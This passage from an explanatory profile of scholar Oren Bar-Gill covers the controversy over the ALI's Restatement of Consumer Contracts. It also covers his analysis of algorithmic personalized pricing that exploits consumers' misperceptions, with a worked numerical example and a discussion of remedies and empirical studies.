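- No court had ever asked whether a term affected the decisions of a substantial number of consumers. A single customer could hardly prove this without a survey or an expert, and since nearly everyone looks at the price, a court could almost never strike down an unfair one.

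They added that few people will sue over a small sum, least of all when the contract sends them to arbitration alone.

Elizabeth Warren, a former vice president of the ALI, also opposed the draft. She had raised concerns about the project in 2017, and on the day of the vote she wrote on Twitter that it would subject people to "abusive contracts they don't negotiate and can't opt out of", as The American Prospect reported. Richard Cordray, a former director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, wrote to the ALI to oppose the draft, according to Public Citizen's *Former CFPB director Richard Cordray opposes the draft Restatement*.

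The Reporters answered the attorneys general on the institute's blog, The ALI Adviser. They said section 2 still required assent, because it bound only customers who agreed to the purchase after reasonable notice. They had taken their definition of procedural unconscionability from *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), the classic case on harsh credit terms, and courts had repeated it since. The question about consumers' decisions was guidance on applying that definition, and judges could still consider bargaining power and a customer's inexperience. Terms in a long list of fine print would ordinarily meet the test. A price could also be unconscionable, and the comments mentioned teaser rates and hidden fees.

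This answers most of the third argument, although the draft's own comments conceded that unconscionability may be harder to establish for a price than for other terms. It does much less to address the difficulty of getting to court. The Reporters acknowledged that difficulty and said that attorneys general would still enforce consumer protection statutes. But their approach depends on judges policing the terms, and arbitration clauses keep most disputes away from judges. McCoy (2025), an adviser to the project and one of Levitin's co-authors, describes this as a bind for the Reporters. She cites a federal study that found consumers recover almost nothing in arbitration.

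Later events also give the attorneys general some support on assent. Bar-Gill and colleagues wrote in 2025 that since the Supreme Court made it harder to strike down arbitration clauses as unconscionable, lower courts had increasingly been rejecting them for lack of proper notice. Judges were now writing pages about font sizes and color contrast instead of discussing whether a clause was fair. The notice requirement therefore does protect some customers, though not in the way its defenders usually have in mind. The Reporters expect this protection to be short-lived, because a business can easily use a larger font. They also fear that very prominent notices will help companies defeat claims of unconscionability or deception.

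### Objections from business

Business groups objected to the protections. In January 2019, ACA International (2019), a trade association for debt collectors, and 12 other associations, including those of the banks and the telecommunications companies, wrote that no court had ever set out a separate law of consumer contracts. They objected most to the draft's rule on deception, which would undo any term that a consumer had accepted because of a "deceptive act or practice". They said the Reporters had taken this wording from consumer protection statutes without citing decisions that applied it as common law. They suggested turning the project from a Restatement into Principles.

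Alan Kaplinsky, a lawyer for banks and an adviser to the project, gave an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *You needn’t click ‘I agree’ to be bound by a website’s terms* (2019). A salesman mistakenly tells a customer that a warranty lasts three years when the contract gives two. Even though he meant no fraud, the customer could use his statement against the written contract. The Reporters would consider this result right because the customer heard the salesman and did not read the contract.

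The complaint about statutes is stronger. Legislatures gave those laws their own limits and remedies, and a judge who adopts their wording in contract law may omit the limits. The Reporters answer that courts already hear both kinds of claim together in consumer cases and look beyond fraud when they do. Legal scholars can reasonably disagree about whether that makes the broader rule part of the common law. Kaplinsky said he could not recall being on the same side as consumer advocates before. He and the advocates agreed that the draft did not restate the law, but they would have changed it in opposite directions.

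### From the 2019 meeting to the courts

The ALI's members debated the draft for about four hours in Washington on May 21, 2019. They approved only section 1, on definitions and scope. They first amended it so that the Restatement would not apply where the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial statutes that the states have adopted, already provides a rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2019). Levitin's motion to strike section 2 failed, but the vote showed how divided the members were. They postponed a motion to convert the project into Principles, and the Reporters did not press for a vote on the other sections.

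The draft came back three years later. In the revised version, the Reporters clarified the rules on assent. They also stated in the introduction that they did not mean to stop the law from developing, which Consumers Union had feared. Turetsky, whose law firm advises businesses, thought the changes on assent had largely satisfied the consumer groups.

They did not satisfy business. In January 2022 a group of current and former general counsels of large companies, including Reid, Allen and Denniston, urged the Council not to approve the text. At the annual meeting in May, the members voted to add a section on interpretation (Malfitano, *ALI approves controversial Restatement of Consumer Contracts at its annual meeting*). Under this section, courts read an unclear term or notice against the business that wrote it, and the business owes a duty of good faith that it cannot disclaim. The members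 then approved the Restatement on May 17, 2022, subject to minor technical changes (Turetsky, 2022, *ALI members approve Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*). Tiger Joyce, the president of the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, responded that the ALI had become an advocacy organization (American Tort Reform Association, 2022, *Controversial Restatement Adopted by American Law Institute*).

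Bar-Gill told NYU Law that he found it gratifying to use his scholarship on something that could affect how courts decide cases. He enjoyed the politics much less, and said the Reporters had been "vigorously attacked from both the left and the right" for protecting consumers too little or too much.

The Reporters did not get everything they wanted either. They had hoped to play down notices, which they think consumers ignore, but courts require them, so the Reporters "halfheartedly but obediently" restated the requirement. Bar-Gill's position on notices is consistent with his usual support for disclosure, because a notice that unread terms exist does not correct a customer's mistake about what she will pay.

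Bar-Gill and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many courts, including state supreme courts, had begun to cite and rely on the Restatement, but they did not name the cases. A court can cite a Restatement for a definition or to disagree with it, so their statement does not show which of the disputed rules judges have adopted.

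## How he came to write on algorithms

While Bar-Gill was drafting the Restatement, he also returned to the question of how sellers can use what they know about their customers, which had come up in his work on cell phones. He and Stone had wanted carriers to share usage records with customers, but a seller can also use such records to decide how much to charge each person. Bar-Gill discussed this possibility in *Big Data, Privacy and Price Discrimination* (2015), a short post for a Harvard law journal's website, and his later work on algorithms builds on it.

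### Charging for a mistake

Price discrimination means charging consumers different prices for the same thing according to their willingness to pay, which is the most each would pay for it. Sellers used to guess willingness to pay from rough categories, as airlines do when they charge business travelers more than tourists. Bar-Gill wrote that a customer's willingness to pay "is not written on her forehead", but a seller with enough data about her income, tastes and habits can come close to knowing it.

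Economists often defend charging different customers different prices. A seller with little competition that must set one price for everybody will set it high and lose some customers who would have paid more than the product costs to make. If it can offer those customers a lower price, they get the product and it still makes a profit. Bar-Gill pointed out that this defense assumes people know what the product is worth to them. The most a customer will pay depends on the benefit she expects. If she overestimates that benefit, a seller that charges her the most she will pay is charging her more than the product is worth to her.

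Bar-Gill developed the idea in his 2019 essay in the University of Chicago Law Review. He gives the example of two people who would benefit equally from a health club and will each go once a month at most. One knows this, but the other expects to go every week and is therefore willing to pay much more. If the club's data suggest that he will accept a higher price, it can charge him that price without identifying his mistake.

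It is uncertain how often sellers do this. Bar-Gill cites a study by Aniko Hannak and colleagues, who collected data from 300 people using 16 shopping and travel websites. They found some personalization on nine of the sites, with prices occasionally differing by hundreds of dollars. The insurer Allstate drew criticism for considering how likely a customer was to compare prices. But Bar-Gill notes that customers who feel cheated may go elsewhere, and that people who get a low price may resell the product to those who would be charged more. His evidence that sellers deliberately look for customers' mistakes is weaker and comes largely from trade publications, such as one that mentions a consumer's "frame of mind".

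### One price or personal prices

In the essay, Bar-Gill compares markets with and without misperception, and with and without price discrimination. He uses graphs, but invented numbers can also illustrate the argument. Suppose a single seller makes a product for $40 a unit, and its real value to 100 consumers ranges evenly from $0 to $100. The consumers either all judge this value correctly or all overestimate it by $40. The seller can either set one price for everyone or charge each person the most they will pay.

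| | Price | Buyers | Consumers' gain | Seller's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, one price | $70 | 30 | $450 | $900 | $1,350 |
| Accurate, personal prices | $40 to $100 | 60 | $0 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Overestimated, one price | $90 | 50 | −$750 | $2,500 | $1,750 |
| Overestimated, personal prices | $40 to $140 | 100 | −$4,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

When consumers judge correctly, personal prices let the seller sell to another 30 people who value the product above its cost. This adds $450 to the total gain. The seller takes all of it, along with the $450 that consumers gained when everyone paid $70. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one cares about who gets the money.

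When consumers overestimate the product, the single price rises to $90. The product is worth an average of $75 to the 50 people who buy at that price, so they lose an average of $15 each. The total is still higher than it was at $70, because the mistake leads more people to buy and all of them value the product above its cost. With personal prices, everyone else buys too. Each buyer pays $40 more than the product is worth to them, and 40 of the buyers value it at less than it costs to make. Those 40 sales waste $800, and the total falls to $1,000.

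If everyone overestimated the product by only $10, personal prices would still raise the total, from about $1,490 to $1,750, but consumers would go from gaining about $260 to losing $700. This matches Bar-Gill's general result that when people overestimate a product, personal prices are worse for consumers but can raise or lower the total. He is less worried about markets in which people underestimate a product, such as health insurance, because the seller can charge only for the benefit customers notice, and customers keep the rest. He also expects underestimation to be less common, since sellers lose sales when it happens.

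Much of the harm also depends on the seller's market power. If competition brought the price down to $40, the people who overestimate by $40 would all buy and gain $1,000 in total. That is less than the $1,800 they would gain if they judged correctly, but better than losing $4,000.

### From an article to a book

Bar-Gill next worked with Sunstein, who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and Inbal Talgam-Cohen, a computer scientist at the Technion. Their 2023 paper, *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, used the term "algorithmic harm" for the injury to consumers when algorithms exploit their biases or lack of information. They applied it to the choice of products as well as to prices. An algorithm that can predict what people will buy might direct a diabetic to a treatment that suits her, or a balding man to a cure that does not work.

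They accept that sellers exploited uninformed customers long before there were algorithms, but in their view a seller can now find out which customers are making which mistakes. Algorithms may also lead customers to make mistakes. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill gave the example of an algorithm that has identified someone who thinks mostly about the present. It might show him one advertisement after another for floating-rate mortgages, which are often cheap at first and expensive later.

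The article came out in August 2023, a month after Harvard announced Bar-Gill and Sunstein's initiative on artificial intelligence and law. According to Harvard Law Today's *Harvard Law School and Berkman Klein Center Announce New Initiative*, the initiative would sponsor faculty and student research and hold conferences, and a book by its two directors would be one of its first products. Oxford University Press published their book, *Algorithmic Harm*, in 2025, after Bar-Gill had returned to NYU.

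The book's central claim is that treating consumers differently generally helps in markets where they are sophisticated, meaning that they have the information they need and can use it. It often does harm where consumers lack information or have biases such as unrealistic optimism. Bar-Gill explained the reasoning to Harvard Magazine by dividing willingness to pay into income, interest in the product, and misperception. He does not object much to prices based on the first two. If a seller charges rich customers more and poor ones less, some people can buy a product they could not otherwise afford. He objects when a customer pays more only because she has a stronger bias than others.

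Bar-Gill and Sunstein extend the argument to workers, investors and voters. The case of workers is close to that of consumers, and Bar-Gill had already described it in 2019. Employers can use data to offer each worker a wage just above the lowest they would accept, and a worker who underestimates the risks of a job will accept too little. The argument fits voters less closely. Politicians can aim messages at people's biases much as advertisers do, but a vote has no price, so one cannot add up gains and losses as in the table.

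Bar-Gill and his colleagues also disagree with much earlier writing on algorithms, which dealt mainly with discrimination by race and sex. They argue that in consumer markets algorithms will often, though not always, reduce such discrimination. One reason is that a seller with better information about each customer has less need to guess willingness to pay from race or sex, as sellers who know little about their customers may do. The economist John List found in 2004, for example, that sports card dealers did this with minority buyers. But Bar-Gill noted in 2019 that willingness to pay is sometimes correlated with race and sex, so an algorithm that uses neither may still charge one group more.

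### Remedies and the law

Bar-Gill considered several remedies in the 2019 essay. He thought a ban on price discrimination was too blunt, and he worried that restricting sellers' data would also deprive consumers of the benefits of personalization. Lenders, for instance, can use data to offer cheaper loans to people who are likely to repay. He found it more promising to personalize the law as well.

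One way to do this is to cap each customer's price at what the product is really worth to her, an idea he adapted from a 2017 student thesis by Ziv Ben-Shahar. In the last row of the table, such a cap would reduce consumers' losses from $4,000 to zero, though they would still gain nothing. It would also raise the total to $1,800, because the seller would no longer sell to anyone who values the product at less than $40. To set the caps, a regulator would have to separate each person's real benefit from her mistakes, which Bar-Gill thought big data might make possible.

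Personalized disclosure is a milder remedy that extends his earlier proposals for telling customers about their own use of a product. The seller would tell each customer how much she is likely to benefit. Bar-Gill admits that sellers may not know this, since they can set profitable prices without separating real benefits from customers' mistakes. Disclosure should be easiest where the benefit depends on use. For example, a health club could tell a new customer how often similar members came after the first month.

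The 2023 article shifted the emphasis from prices to the algorithms that set them. Bar-Gill and colleagues want regulators to be able to find out how an algorithm treats different customers. This might help when the law requires proof of what a seller knew or intended, which is hard to establish if the seller doesn't know how its algorithm sets a price. They also suggest building limits into the code so that less informed or more biased customers cannot do much worse than others. If nobody can explain an algorithm, regulators could look at its results. Bar-Gill told Harvard Magazine that evidence of sophisticated customers paying less than unsophisticated ones should be enough to trigger legal scrutiny.

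New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires much less. Most businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must say so beside the price. A European Union rule that has applied since May 2022 likewise requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have personalized a price by automated means. Neither law requires sellers to tell customers whether they are paying more than other people or how much they are likely to benefit from the product. The laws also don't cap prices or provide for testing the algorithms. A notice may still discourage personalized pricing if it makes customers suspicious enough to shop elsewhere, a kind of pressure Bar-Gill mentioned in 2019.

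Some older American laws may apply more broadly. Civil rights laws already forbid some price differences based on race or sex. Consumer protection laws forbid unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, and Bar-Gill thinks they may cover higher prices for less sophisticated customers, but that depends on how regulators and courts interpret them.

### Critics of the book

Akin Akinbusoye, who manages technology projects, reviewed the book in CEME's *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*. He thinks that dividing consumers into two types oversimplifies, because someone who understands one kind of product may not understand another. Bar-Gill and Sunstein had anticipated this objection. In the book, the two labels are shorthand for how likely people are to make mistakes, and the 2023 article describes "a continuum, not a dichotomy".

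That is a reasonable answer for the theory, but a regulator comparing the prices paid by more and less sophisticated customers has to decide which group each real customer belongs in. Income complicates the comparison further. Bar-Gill suggested in 2019 that richer people may make smaller mistakes because they can pay for advice. An algorithm might therefore charge a poorer customer less because of her income and more because of her mistakes. These effects could cancel out, and a regulator who looked only at prices would then miss the harm.

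Akinbusoye also doubts that regulators have the skill or independence to keep up with large technology companies. Bar-Gill and Sunstein propose that regulators use their own algorithms to monitor sellers' algorithms. They argue that this is more manageable than it sounds because a few large companies and a small number of developers supply most pricing algorithms. Having few suppliers reduces the number of systems to check, but it does not resolve the doubt about regulators' independence from political influence, since a few large companies can lobby more easily than many small ones.

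Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) replied to comments on the book in the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*. They acknowledge that their preferred remedies face feasibility problems, and they discuss the benefits of personalization and the drawbacks of forbidding it. They also ask whether an algorithm could be said to have an unconscious.

### Who gains from personal prices

The best-supported objection to banning personalized prices is that a ban would hurt some customers. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that personalized pricing mostly means discounts for people who would otherwise not buy, often people with lower incomes. It adds that a store unsure of the most a customer would pay will often charge less than its best guess, which leaves her with some of the gain. CCIA has an obvious interest in the matter, but it can cite a careful experiment.

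*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes a 2015 experiment with ZipRecruiter, an online service that helps employers find job candidates. ZipRecruiter was charging small businesses $99 a month. For about a month, Dubé and Misra showed each of 7,867 new business customers one of ten prices from $19 to $399, chosen at random. They used what the businesses had reported about themselves and their vacancies to estimate how each kind of customer responds to price.

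ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little to maximize its profit. Dubé and Misra estimated that the most profitable single price was $327, which would raise profit by 55%, and that personalized prices would raise it by another 19%. When they tested personalized prices on a new group of customers, profits rose about as predicted. Customers as a whole did worse with personalized prices than with the most profitable single price, but more than 60% of them, mostly smaller businesses, did better. Dubé and Misra also found that partly restricting the data a seller may use can leave customers worse off.

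However, they compare against $327, a price ZipRecruiter was not charging. The lowest estimated personal price was $126, so every customer would have paid more than the old price of $99. Dubé and Misra reply that the company would eventually have discovered it could charge more, and it did raise its standard price to $249 soon after the first experiment.

*Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published in Microeconomic Insights, summarizes a ride-hailing study that offers similar evidence about individual consumers. The study estimates that personal prices would reduce riders' total gain by 2–3% but leave 62.5% of them better off. The losses fall on riders willing to pay more for a shorter wait. A complete ban could therefore hurt many of the people it was meant to protect, which supports Bar-Gill's preference for narrower rules.

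Neither result settles whether sellers profit from misperception. Dubé and Misra studied businesses buying from a single company, and they say that competition, or customers' anger at unequal prices, could change the outcome. They also inferred what the service was worth to a business from what it would pay. For the consumers in the table who overestimate the product's value by $40, the same method would show a gain of $1,250 at the single price and no gain or loss with personal prices, when they actually lose $750 and $4,000. To detect such losses, a researcher would have to follow customers after the sale and see what they got for their money, as Bar-Gill and Stone did with phone bills.
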